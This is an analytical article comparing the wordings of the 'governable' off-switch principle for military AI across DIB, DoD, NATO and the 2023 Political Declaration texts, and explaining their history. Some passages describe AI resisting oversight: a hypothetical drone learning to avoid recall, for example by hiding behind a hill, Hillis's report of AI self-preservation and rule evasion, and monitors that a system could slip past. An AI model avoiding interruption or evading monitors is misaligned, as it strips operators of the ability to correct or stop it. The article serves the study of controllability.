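# The "governable" principle for military AI: how its wording changed from the US Defense Innovation Board to NATO and the Political Declaration

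## What is the governable principle, and which texts carry it?

The governable principle is a design rule for military artificial intelligence (AI) under which a system should do its intended job, be able to detect and avoid unintended effects, and include a way to stop it. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, proposed the principle in October 2019. The department adopted it in altered form in February 2020, and NATO rewrote it in 2021 under the name "governability". In 2023 the US State Department included it in an international declaration, which had two versions with different wording.

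Suppose an army uses a drone to patrol the fence around an air base, with software that steers it and looks for intruders. One night the drone detects a truck outside the fence and follows it down the road toward a border with hostile troops on the other side. Nobody ordered the chase. The drone follows the truck because its software ranks a moving target above the patrol route. If the army has followed the governable principle, the drone can detect that it has left its assigned area, and a person or a device can break off the chase or shut down the software.

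The governable principle is one of five the board proposed. The other four concern human responsibility for AI systems, unintended bias, engineers' understanding of the systems they build, and testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, only the governable principle addresses the risk that an autonomous system will take an unintended, possibly lethal action. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, summarized the principle in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* by saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such a system.

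The governable principle covers other military AI as well as weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the State Department's text, count decision aids for commanders, payroll and accounting systems, and software for recruiting and promoting personnel as military AI.

### Who issued the texts, and what force they have

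Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), whose members came from industry, universities and think tanks. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), department leaders asked the board for a set of AI ethics principles in July 2018. The members unanimously approved the principles at a public meeting on October 31, 2019.

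That vote was not binding, and the department alone would decide what to do with the recommendations. The board operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs committees of outside advisers, and its report, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, states that the board "does not speak for DoD". The board no longer exists as a separate body. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Science Board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

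The Department of Defense (DoD), or the Pentagon, runs the US armed forces. The Trump administration has rebranded it as the War Department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board*. In 2020 the department adopted the principles, which had been only advice, as official policy for combat and non-combat uses, and it made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for coordinating the work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Because the policy is the department's own and not a statute, the department can revise it or let it lapse in practice. The department's January 2026 AI strategy omits the principles, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

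NATO included its version of the principle in its AI strategy, as one of six Principles of Responsible Use (PRUs). They use the wording "Allies and NATO commit to ensuring", so the commitment covers member states as well as the alliance's own bodies. The commitment carries little legal weight. NATO presents the PRUs as a baseline for its members, some of which already had national principles, and specifies that they do not supersede existing national or international obligations.

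The US State Department sponsors the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Governments that endorse it commit to carrying out its measures, making their commitment public and releasing appropriate information about how they are doing so. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop the declaration, and his co-author Chris Jenks write that it is not legally binding and neither changes states' existing obligations under international law nor adds new ones. A government that endorsed it and then fielded a drone with no means of recall would break a public promise, but it would break the law only if it also violated some other rule.

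Many governments think this is too little. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, places the declaration in the context of a long campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposes. It quotes an official of the group Stop Killer Robots, who called the February 2023 text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". By the end of October 2023, the State Department had not named any endorsing states.

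Support grew quickly after that. Steene and Jenks report that Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on November 1. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gives a total of 47 later that month. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) puts it at 54 by the time the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024.

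### Six wordings in four years

Two of the six wordings, the board's draft and its amended version, come from the same day. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) and GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* both printed the draft. The members' deliberations at the meeting centered on the "off switch question", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The board amended the governable principle at the last minute, according to a news report reposted as Asymmetric Dialogue's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019).

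The table's date for the revised declaration comes from AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI governance documents. The right-hand column gives each text's shut-off clause, the part about disengaging or deactivating a system.

| Date | Text | Shut-off clause |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2019 | DIB, draft | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
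| October 31, 2019 | DIB, amended text | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| February 24, 2020 | DoD, adopted principle | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |
| October 22, 2021 | NATO, published summary of its AI strategy | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when they show "unintended behaviour" |
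| February 16, 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |
| November 9, 2023 | Political Declaration, revised version | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when they show "unintended behavior" |

### What the key words mean

None of these texts defines "disengage" or "deactivate". The long supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* has a glossary of 17 terms, but it doesn't include either word, "unintended behavior" or "escalation". DoD and NATO published no definitions of these terms with their principles. Both versions of the declaration define only AI and autonomy, the first as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

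We have to rely on the ordinary meanings of "disengage" and "deactivate". To disengage a system is to make it stop its current task, without necessarily switching it off. To deactivate it is to switch off the system or the faulty function. An operator who orders the patrol drone back to its fence has disengaged it. An operator who disables the tracking software and flies the drone home by hand has deactivated a function. Switching off the whole drone in mid-air would also be deactivation, but the drone would probably fall on whatever was below, so the choice between these actions can matter a good deal.

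Michael McQuade, the board member who presented the principles, seems to have meant the narrower kind of deactivation. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, he speaks of being able to "disengage and deactivate that behavior", which need not mean the entire system. The board's supporting document also describes milder responses for a system operating outside the uses its designers planned for, such as asking a human operator for guidance or halting.

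Unintended behavior is anything a system does that the people who designed or deployed it did not mean it to do. It need not be unlawful, or even harmful. Steene and Jenks note that lawful conduct can have unintended consequences. A drone that patrols the wrong stretch of fence, for example, breaks no law of war. Whether behavior counts as unintended depends on how clearly someone has written down what the system is meant to do. The board covered this under another principle, "reliable", which called for every AI system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". If the army never specified where its drone may fly, nobody can say with confidence that the drone has left its area.

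Escalation is a rise in the level or scope of a conflict. A machine's behavior is escalatory if it causes such a rise, as the drone's might if the troops across the border took it for the start of an attack. The board worried in particular about unintended interactions between American systems and an adversary's, in which each side's machines react to the other's.

### The parts of each wording

The six wordings differ in small ways that are easy to miss in a long sentence. Dividing each text into the same parts makes these differences easier to follow, since it shows how the drafters filled each part or left it empty.

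The texts differ partly in who holds the duty. The board described what "DoD AI systems" should be like but didn't name anyone who must make them so. DoD's sentence begins with "The Department", and the declaration is addressed to states. If the patrol drone turns out to have no recall command, a critic at least knows whom to ask when the text names a duty-holder.

"Should" expresses advice, which suits a board that could only recommend, while "will" states what an organization intends to do. The effect of either verb also depends on the standing of the document, since "will" in a text that binds nobody may achieve less than "should" in an order that officers have to obey.

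Every version also specifies what the system must be able to detect and avoid. In the board's text this is "unintended harm or disruption", and a footnote in the supporting document defines "harm" broadly to include damage to the department's own communications and to its ability to run operations or make decisions. Detection and avoidance come before any stop. For example, a drone that detects the edge of its patrol area and turns around meets this requirement without anyone having to stop it.

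The trigger is the condition under which the shut-off clause applies. In all six wordings, it is some form of unintended behavior by the system, even if no damage has occurred. The drone's operator could act as soon as the drone left the fence, long before it came near the border.

Either a person or a machine may do the stopping. If a machine does it, the stop is an automated disengagement, with no human decision at that moment. The machine can be quite simple. Milo Medin, a Google executive on the board, told reporters that separate hardware or a dedicated processor could supervise the software and make sure it never did a forbidden thing. For the drone, that might be a chip that compares its position with a fixed map and cuts off the pursuit at a set line. Steene and Jenks give the more drastic example of AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems on space launch vehicles, which can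 react much faster than a human controller. A drafter can name the person, the machine or both, or leave the matter open.

The last part is whether the ability to stop the system is a requirement or only an example of how to comply. The phrases "such as" and "for example" make disengagement one acceptable response and allow others that the drafters did not list. Even the stricter wordings call only for the ability to stop a system and do not oblige anyone to use it. An army that fitted its drone with a working recall command, but chose to let the chase continue, would comply with the shut-off clause in all six versions.

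## Why did the Defense Innovation Board want military AI to have an off switch?

The Defense Innovation Board expected military AI to fail, sometimes in ways that would surprise the people who had built it. Testing would catch many faults but not all, so the Defense Department would need a way to stop a system that went wrong in the field. The members agreed on this, but on the morning of the vote they argued over whether the text had to say that a human could stop the system.

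### How the board wrote the principles

The Defense Department asked for the principles after Google employees protested against the company's work on a military AI program. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, reports that some 4,000 employees signed a petition calling on Google to quit Project Maven, which used AI to identify suspected militants, possibly as targets for drone attack. Google said it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon still needed Silicon Valley's engineers, and in Klare's view its leaders asked for the principles to show that they would use AI ethically.

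The supporting document that the Defense Innovation Board published with its main report lists Klare, a fellow of the Arms Control Association, among the experts it consulted. The association also submitted a formal statement asking that people keep control of every weapons system and that an autonomous system shut down automatically if it loses contact with its operators. It made this proposal well before the board's members debated an automated stop in public.

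Eric Schmidt, the chairman, gave the task to the board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. In August 2018 the department formed an informal working group to help. Its members came from about 25 organizations, including the armed services, their lawyers and the Joint Staff, and from some foreign partners. Between January and April 2019 the board met invited experts in closed sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They included Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, a page from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, McQuade recalled that opinions ranged as far as those of "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI".

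Members of the public could speak at separate listening sessions. The board had to cancel the one at Harvard because a federal government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice of such meetings. At the Stanford session, covered in VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*, Microsoft's director of ethics and society, Mira Lane, urged the board to consider how AI would affect soldiers' lives and what an international arms race could lead to. The board also received almost 200 pages of written comments.

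Heather Roff, an outside expert the government attached to the board for this project, wrote the supporting document with the subcommittee's members. The document draws on briefing papers about human control of autonomous weapons that she had written for diplomats negotiating on the subject. Roff, the members and the staff first mapped the sets of AI principles other organizations had published. They began with 25 draft principles of their own, according to Federal News Network, and cut the list to five.

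More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials then attended a session to "cross-examine" the draft principles. The board said their comments revealed operational problems that the principles might unintentionally make worse, and that it refined its recommendations to preserve ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness". It also held a classified "red team" session, in which participants attacked the principles using current intelligence about military AI, and a tabletop exercise with realistic policy scenarios. The supporting document does not match particular comments to particular changes, but a footnote to its explanation of the governable principle makes one large concession to military practice, concerning weapons that cannot be called back.

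### The argument for being able to stop a system

The supporting document's explanation starts with the prediction that "AI systems will fail to achieve their stated function", and that they may fail in surprising ways. One reason, given in an earlier chapter, is that AI makes mistakes no person would make. For example, an image classifier can confuse a turtle with a rifle, and engineers may be unable to tell exactly what caused the error. Knowing how tired soldiers make mistakes therefore gives an operator little help in predicting how the software will fail.

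The board asked for better testing under a separate principle, "reliable", but it doubted that testing could ever be complete. For example, a team might test the patrol drone from the first section on every vehicle on the base and never think of a truck towing a boat. The department also planned to combine many AI systems in layers, and the board acknowledged that nobody may be able to test or simulate every situation such a combination could meet. Conditions in the real world also change after testing ends.

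Since some failures will get through, the board wanted designers to prepare for them, starting with an "ontology of potential failures". This is an organized list of the kinds of failure, with the scope and scale of harm each could cause. The board's examples include manipulation by an adversary, an influence the designers left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and trouble between the machine and the people working with it. This list helps designers choose a stopping mechanism. If an enemy has jammed the drone's radio link, a recall command is useless and only a device on board can end the chase. If the sensors feeding that device are at fault, the operator may have to act.

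The board wanted both designers and users to have the catalogue, and it asked them to study each system's characteristics. It pointed to a 2019 survey by scholars at Cambridge University and elsewhere of the features that affect safety, such as how a system interacts with its surroundings and how people can supervise it.

The document also recommends that engineers build complex systems for isolation or "graceful failure". Isolation keeps a fault in one part from spreading to the others. A system that fails gracefully loses some of its functions without collapsing or doing damage as it fails. For the drone, isolation might mean that the tracking software has no control over the flight computer's landing routine, so an operator can cut off the tracking software and still rely on the landing routine. These designs matter for the shut-off clause because stopping a system can itself be dangerous,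 as when a drone loses power in mid-air.

The document also calls for AI systems to monitor themselves. Depending on the risk, they "need to know when they do not know something" and to detect when they have left their intended domain of use, so that they can ask an operator for guidance or halt. According to a footnote, the recommendation applies mainly to high-risk uses in less mature areas of application.

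Self-monitoring is the most demanding item on the list. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) said it would require more awareness, both of the system itself and of its surroundings, than the AI of the day had. This is true only of the harder cases. A drone needs only a position fix and a map to detect that it has crossed a boundary. It is much harder to detect that the object in its camera is unlike anything in its training data, and a classifier that confuses turtles with rifles may assign high confidence to the wrong label.

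The board's document says that humans remain responsible for AI systems but cannot be "in the loop" at every moment, because of the number of interactions, the time available and the cost, so the board did not assume that a person would be watching. The board also warns that tightly coupled systems engaging an adversary's systems could produce a "flash war", an unintended conflict that develops faster than anyone can intervene. Leaders normally defuse a crisis with what the board calls "off-ramps", political or diplomatic moves that let both sides step back. Fast machines might leave no time to devise and communicate them.

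The board looked for a remedy in the stock market, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission had introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading automatically once prices hit a set threshold. As military equivalents, the board suggested limiting the type or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorization for some operations. None of these would resolve a crisis, since a circuit breaker only stops the machines long enough for people to decide what to do. The need for that time is also the best argument for letting a machine trigger the shutdown.

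Finally, the board said the department should not use a system at all if its operators understand, before deployment, that using it to its full extent may cause unintended harm. Having an off switch therefore does not justify deploying a system with a known dangerous fault.

### Safe interruptibility

The board cited two technical papers about stopping machines that learn to support its advice on architecture. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favors the actions that bring more of it.

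An interruption can distort that learning. Suppose the patrol drone keeps learning in the field and earns reward for every vehicle it tracks. Each time it follows one past the fence, the operator calls it back, and it loses the reward it would have earned. The drone may learn to avoid the stretch of fence beside the road, where the recalls happen, leaving it unguarded. If flying behind a hill blocks the recall signal, the drone may learn to do that. The reward is enough to cause this behavior, even if no one programs the drone to want to survive.

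Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed the problem in 2016, in the first of the two papers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for AI, describes their question as how to design agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". According to the second paper that the board cited, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they define an agent as safely interruptible if the expected value of the behavior it eventually learns is the same whether or not anyone interrupts it during training. The agent should learn how the world works without learning when people tend to stop it.

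Orseau and Armstrong's approach treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's chosen action. Whether the override corrupts the learning then depends on the formula the agent learns by. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the total future reward. After every step it moves the score toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

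where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and "max" selects the highest-scoring next action a′. The action that the agent really takes next does not appear. If the operator forces the drone to turn back, the formula still uses the score of the best action available, so the recall does not lower the score of the step before it.

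A related method, Sarsa, moves the score toward r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next. With Sarsa, a forced recall does lower the score of whatever led up to it, so the drone learns to avoid those situations. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, methods like Sarsa are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

The board summarized this work by saying that reinforcement learning agents "can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions from operators". That is true for some agents, under conditions that the summary omits. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the 2016 method works only if an added parameter in the learning equation changes slowly enough. It proposes instead to switch the interrupted agent to a simulation, where it continues to act and collect reward as if it were still operating, so that it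 has no incentive to avoid interruption.

The board added that the research "also extends to multi-agent and dynamic environments", which made it interesting for use in the open world. The 2017 paper covers several agents at once, but it starts from the finding that the earlier solution fails in that setting. Its example is a group of self-driving cars. Each car may use a learning method that is safe on its own, but the cars also learn from one another's behavior, so interrupting one changes what the others observe. Similarly, if operators keep recalling one drone in a squadron from the north gate, its neighbors may learn to expect a gap there. The paper introduced a new definition, "dynamic safe interruptibility", because the old one did not suit groups of learning agents.

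This work is also of limited use for the shut-off clause. Safe interruptibility concerns how a stop affects learning, and it assumes that the stop works. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines when an agent has reason to let a human switch it off, whereas Orseau and Armstrong examine when switching it off leaves its learning undisturbed. Safe interruptibility is also irrelevant to a system whose engineers freeze its learning before deployment, since such a system cannot learn from a recall. The board partly recognized this when it described safe interruption as difficult "particularly" for systems that continually learn.

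The wider problem is called corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resistance. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes several approaches, such as adjusting the reward so that the agent is indifferent to being shut down, building an agent that behaves as if shutdown will never happen, or keeping it uncertain about its own goals so that it has reason to defer to people. The review also cites an argument that detecting misbehavior as early as possible is an essential part of corrigibility, because otherwise the harm may happen before anyone uses the off switch. The board's governable principle likewise covers both detection and disengagement.

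None of these approaches has solved corrigibility, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still called an open problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that, for agents that simply maximize a running total of a single reward, no reward function can guarantee all five of the standard criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut down, which brings zero reward from then on, or tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn in a step. The result doesn't rule out corrigible agents of other designs, and work on them continues; *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) still cites the 2016 paper. But the board's readers in 2019 could have concluded that the research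 was closer to a general solution than it was then or is now.

### What the footnotes concede

Two footnotes explain what the Board meant by the governable principle. The first, number 84, gives "harm" the broad meaning mentioned earlier, which includes damage to the department's own systems and operations. But under the "equitable" principle, which deals with unintended bias, the word refers to harm to persons.

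This wide meaning of harm brings a lot of routine software under the principle. A supply program that sends the wrong spare parts to an air base hurts nobody, but it can keep aircraft on the ground, which counts as harm under the footnote. Switching a system off can therefore be harmful too, if it damages operations. Switching off a malfunctioning missile defense program during an attack, for example, may do more damage than letting it run. The principle contains no rule for weighing one harm against the other, and it leaves the decision to whoever controls the switch.

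Footnote 85 discusses the off switch. It first notes that AI systems may behave differently from conventional ones, to the point of "AI on AI adversarial or other 'flash crash' evolution". A flash crash is a sudden collapse in market prices that automated trading programs make worse by reacting to one another. The military counterpart is the "flash war" that the document warns of elsewhere.

The footnote calls the idea of requiring a complete shutdown for every military AI system "worth discussing", then gives a reason to hold back. The department might already use non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", so "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". The footnote names no such system, but an artillery shell is one example. Nobody can call a shell back once a crew has fired it, and no one thinks the army should give up artillery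 for that reason. This raises the question of why a guided weapon with AI on board should have to meet a stricter test.

The comparison is partly persuasive. A weapon in the last second of its flight may be impossible to recall whether or not it contains AI, and a strict rule could forbid the AI version even if it were more accurate and killed fewer bystanders. But the most important difference here is predictability. The crew cannot recall a shell, but they know quite well where it will land because it makes no choices after it leaves the barrel. A system that selects its own course can surprise its operators after launch, and the board's whole argument for the governable principle is based on the likelihood that it will. Holding AI weapons to the same standard as older weapons is therefore reasonable only while they are about as predictable.

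In the footnote, the board acknowledges this difference. It says that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and that this is why it framed the principle as it did. The wording is a compromise, because it covers an ability to disengage or deactivate but does not specify that the whole system must shut down or that the ability must last until the final moment. The explanatory text is looser still, because it twice qualifies safe interruption with "where appropriate". This compromise fits the aims stated in the board's main report, which describes the principles as designed neither to gloss over contentious issues nor to restrict the department's capabilities.

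### The amendment of October 31, 2019

Danny Hillis, a computer theorist and co-founder of the company Applied Invention, did not think the draft was clear enough. He joined the board's meeting at Georgetown University remotely. The agenda allowed half an hour for the AI principles. The minutes of the Defense Innovation Board list seven main participants in the debate on the off switch, including Hillis, McQuade, Medin and Schmidt, and note that technical difficulties made the deliberation "challenging".

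Hillis told the meeting that AI systems can develop behavior that their designers find very hard to predict. When he had tried to govern such systems, he had found them "discovering very tricky ways around the rules". Some of that behavior was self-preserving, which he considered one of the most dangerous things about AI. His worry closely resembles the one behind research on interruptibility, that a system could learn to avoid being stopped because being stopped reduces its reward.

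According to Defense Daily (2019), Hillis asked the board to state explicitly that all of the department's AI systems should have a reliable way for a human to deactivate them if required. Schmidt then proposed language under which either a human or an automatic system could deactivate a system that was out of order. The board accepted the new language and then voted.

The draft included the ability to "disengage or deactivate" errant systems. The final text changed this to the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Hillis had asked for human deactivation in every system. Schmidt's formula included the word "human" but made human deactivation one of two alternatives. Hillis's rule would also have come close to the higher bar that footnote 85 warned against.

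According to Breaking Defense, Milo Medin, the Google executive on the board, told reporters after the meeting that the change had not been strictly necessary, because the original wording also allowed a human to stop an errant system. But Hillis, he said, "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin was more interested in how an automated stop would work. He explained that it need not use AI. Conventional software with predictable IF-THEN rules could monitor the cleverer but less predictable AI, and in some cases a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compares this to the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

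Medin's proposal is a fairly good answer to Hillis. A program that is good at getting around rules may still get around an IF-THEN rule, especially if the rule measures the wrong thing. For example, a monitor that checks only the drone's distance from the base won't stop it from chasing a truck in circles just inside the limit. A physical cut-out is much harder to evade, because it doesn't depend on anything the software has learned. But both devices require someone to know in advance which actions to forbid, and the board had started from the premise that AI fails in ways nobody foresees. A human with a switch can respond to a failure the designers didn't foresee, provided there is time.

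Medin recognized that the simple approach would be harder to apply to cyber operations. He told Federal News Network that they are much more complicated than physical ones, because the military cannot limit their scope in the same way and the systems may be linked to others with consequences that are harder to understand. Software moving through a network may have no equivalent of the geographic boundary that engineers can set for a drone.

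McQuade said the language is neutral on whether a human, an automated system without AI, or an AI stops the system. He cared more that the department could detect when a system was doing something it was not meant to do, and deactivate it. He told Defense Daily that whether the machine or people did so was "probably not as relevant" as the general principle. Schmidt put more weight on people. In the Federal News Network report, he spoke of a line that the department should not cross because doing so would violate "human control, human responsibility". The four members supported the same sentence but had rather different ideas of its purpose.

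### Why the press told it differently

The first news reports differ on what the board had changed and why. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* printed the draft wording and treated the amendment as a clarification, reporting that the board had agreed to make clear that humans or automatic functions should be able to deactivate a faulty system. It also reported that Schmidt called the issue the "off button concern". Breaking Defense likewise presents the new phrase as a more specific version of the old one. Klare describes a more serious objection from unnamed board members, who argued that the draft "left too much to chance".

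VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* reports a different amendment, in which the members agreed to add the words "for human disengagement of deployed systems", with no mention of automated stops. Under that wording, the principle would guarantee an off switch for a human to press. The published text contradicts this account. The debate had a poor connection, so the reporter may have caught Hillis's request and missed Schmidt's broader formula. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Urged to Create Off Switch for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also simplifies the principle, describing it as a call for an emergency switch and leaving out the requirement to detect problems and the milder option of disengaging.

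The other accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each report followed the board member its writer had listened to. Defense Daily quotes Hillis at the meeting itself, where he saw a gap in the draft and wanted a substantive guarantee. Medin spoke afterward as if the draft already covered the point and was only loosely phrased. Klare wrote for readers concerned about nuclear crises, so he had reason to stress the gap.

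### What the new grammar allows

The draft supports Hillis better than Medin's recollection suggests. In its wording, "DoD AI systems" should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm "and disengage or deactivate deployed systems". Read literally, this means the AI does the disengaging. Breaking Defense read it that way, as a proposal that military AI should diagnose itself and shut down whatever is causing the problem. The sentence doesn't mention a human operator, though a reader could assume that one might step in as well.

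The amendment turned the verbs into nouns. The final text requires a system to have the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The AI no longer has to act, as long as a person or an automated mechanism can stop it. The wording now covers both an outside supervisor of the sort Medin described and an operator with a recall button.

The wording uses "or" twice, so a designer can comply with either a human or an automated stop, and with either disengagement or deactivation. A drone that its operator can call back but that has no automatic limit would comply, even if it might start a fight before the operator could react. So would a drone with an automatic boundary and no recall button, which is what Hillis wanted to rule out. "Human and automated" would have required both kinds of stop, but the senior officers might well have resisted the added weight and expense and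 the loss of flexibility.

The amendment did not change which behavior triggers the clause. Both versions apply to "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Because "or other" covers every other kind of unintended behavior, the word "escalatory" does not change the clause's scope, but it shows designers which failure the board feared most. Neither version covers escalation that a commander intends, so a system that escalates on orders does not violate this principle.

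Neither version specifies who decides that behavior is unintended. The designers of an automated stop decide in advance, when they write the rule or set the boundary, while a human operator decides on the spot, perhaps within seconds and with only the system's own display to go by. The board left this question open in the text it sent to the Pentagon, which adopted the principle four months later without the words "human or automated" or "escalatory".

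## What did the Pentagon change when it adopted the principle in 2020?

The Pentagon kept the governable principle's name and general structure but rewrote almost every phrase. It explicitly made itself responsible for carrying out the principle and widened the range of effects its AI should avoid. It also deleted the words "human or automated" and "escalatory or other". An official told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes, but that doesn't explain why those particular words were deleted.

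Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted the five principles on February 21, 2020, according to a memorandum from the Department of Defense (2021). The department released Esper's own memo on February 24, when Shanahan and Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, presented the principles to reporters. The Defense Innovation Board had expected some redrafting. It wrote in its report that the department would "ultimately determine the exact principles it wishes to adopt", and added twelve recommendations that it thought would help whatever the wording.

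GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the board's and the Pentagon's lists "just about identical". But Nathan Strout, in a report carried by Navy Times, printed both versions of the shut-off clause. The table compares the board's amended text with the wording that the U.S. Department of Defense announced.

| Part | Board, October 2019 (amended) | Department, February 2020 |
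|---|---|---|
| Duty | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" |
| Purpose | "to fulfill their intended function" | "to fulfill their intended functions" |
| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" |
| Shut-off clause | "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
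| Trigger | "that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

### A duty for the department

The Pentagon turned the board's advice into a commitment by changing "should be designed" to "The Department will design and engineer." The board had introduced its five principles by saying that the department "should set the goal" of using AI in these ways.

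The department buys some of its AI from outside suppliers, and it was cautious about what it would ask of them. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that officials said at the briefing they would not field anything that fell short of the principles. But Shanahan spoke only of "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to follow them, and said, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it." A company could therefore deliver a drone with no recall command without breaching its contract, and the department would have to notice the omission before sending the drone to a base.

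### From "systems" to "capabilities"

The board had defined an "AI system" as a system with an AI component, including one made up of other systems. The department's announcement does not define "capabilities", but in ordinary use the word is wider, since it can mean a single function or a piece of software as well as a whole machine. The drone's tracking software is itself a capability, and would still be one if the army moved it to another aircraft. The department read the word broadly in its 2021 memorandum, which applies the principles to AI capabilities "of any scale", for business as well as for war.

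This widens the first half of the principle, but the shut-off clause still refers to "deployed systems". Suppose the base's cameras, drones and guard posts all use one image-recognition service in a distant data center. The service is certainly an AI capability, so the department must design it to detect and avoid unintended consequences, but it is less clear whether it is a "deployed system" that someone must be able to stop. A program manager who wanted to avoid the expense of a shut-off could argue that only the drones count as deployed systems.

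The plural "functions" is a smaller change in the same direction. It allows for software with more than one function, and those functions can conflict. The drone is meant to patrol the fence and track intruders, but when it follows the truck down the road, it is tracking an intruder instead of patrolling the fence. Whether that behavior is unintended depends on which function its designers ranked higher.

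### From "harm or disruption" to "consequences"

A consequence can be harmful, harmless or welcome, so the new word covers much more than the old ones. It also prevents some disputes. If the drone crosses the border, turns around and flies home unnoticed, an officer could deny that it caused any harm or disruption, but the crossing was plainly an unintended consequence.

Taken literally, however, the new text requires the impossible, because every flight has effects that nobody planned, such as waking people in a nearby village or wearing out a bearing early. A team can't avoid all of them, so it has to choose which ones matter. The earlier phrase "harm or disruption" at least limited the choice to bad effects, while the adopted wording is broader and less clear about which effects to avoid.

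The board's report also mentions unintended consequences, but calls them "potential unintended negative consequences". The department's principle omits "negative". Including that word would have kept most of the new wording's extra breadth without requiring designers to address harmless effects.

### A return to the draft

The department changed the shut-off clause back to almost the same wording the board had before Danny Hillis asked for an explicit human off switch. In that earlier draft, which Klare quotes, the clause matches the department's word for word except that it includes "escalatory or other". The department removed the amendment's nouns and its phrase "human or automated", and so dropped the compromise the members had worked out on the morning of the vote.

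Read literally, the draft left it to the AI itself to disengage a misbehaving system. The department also changed the wording outside that clause, so that its sentence begins with "The Department", and it is unclear what the phrase "while possessing the ability" attaches to. If it attaches to the capabilities, the AI must be able to stop a misbehaving system. If it attaches to the department, the department must be able to stop it, through its people or its machines. An engineer could satisfy the first reading with a supervisor chip on board a drone, and the second with a recall button at the base.

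Deleting "human or automated" did more to make the text vague than to narrow it. The board's "or" already allowed a designer to provide only one kind of stop, and the adopted wording does too. The department removed the statement that both kinds were acceptable, along with the sentence's only mention of a human. It also changed the board's "Human beings" to "DoD personnel" in the "responsible" principle, so the word "human" appears nowhere in the five principles it adopted.

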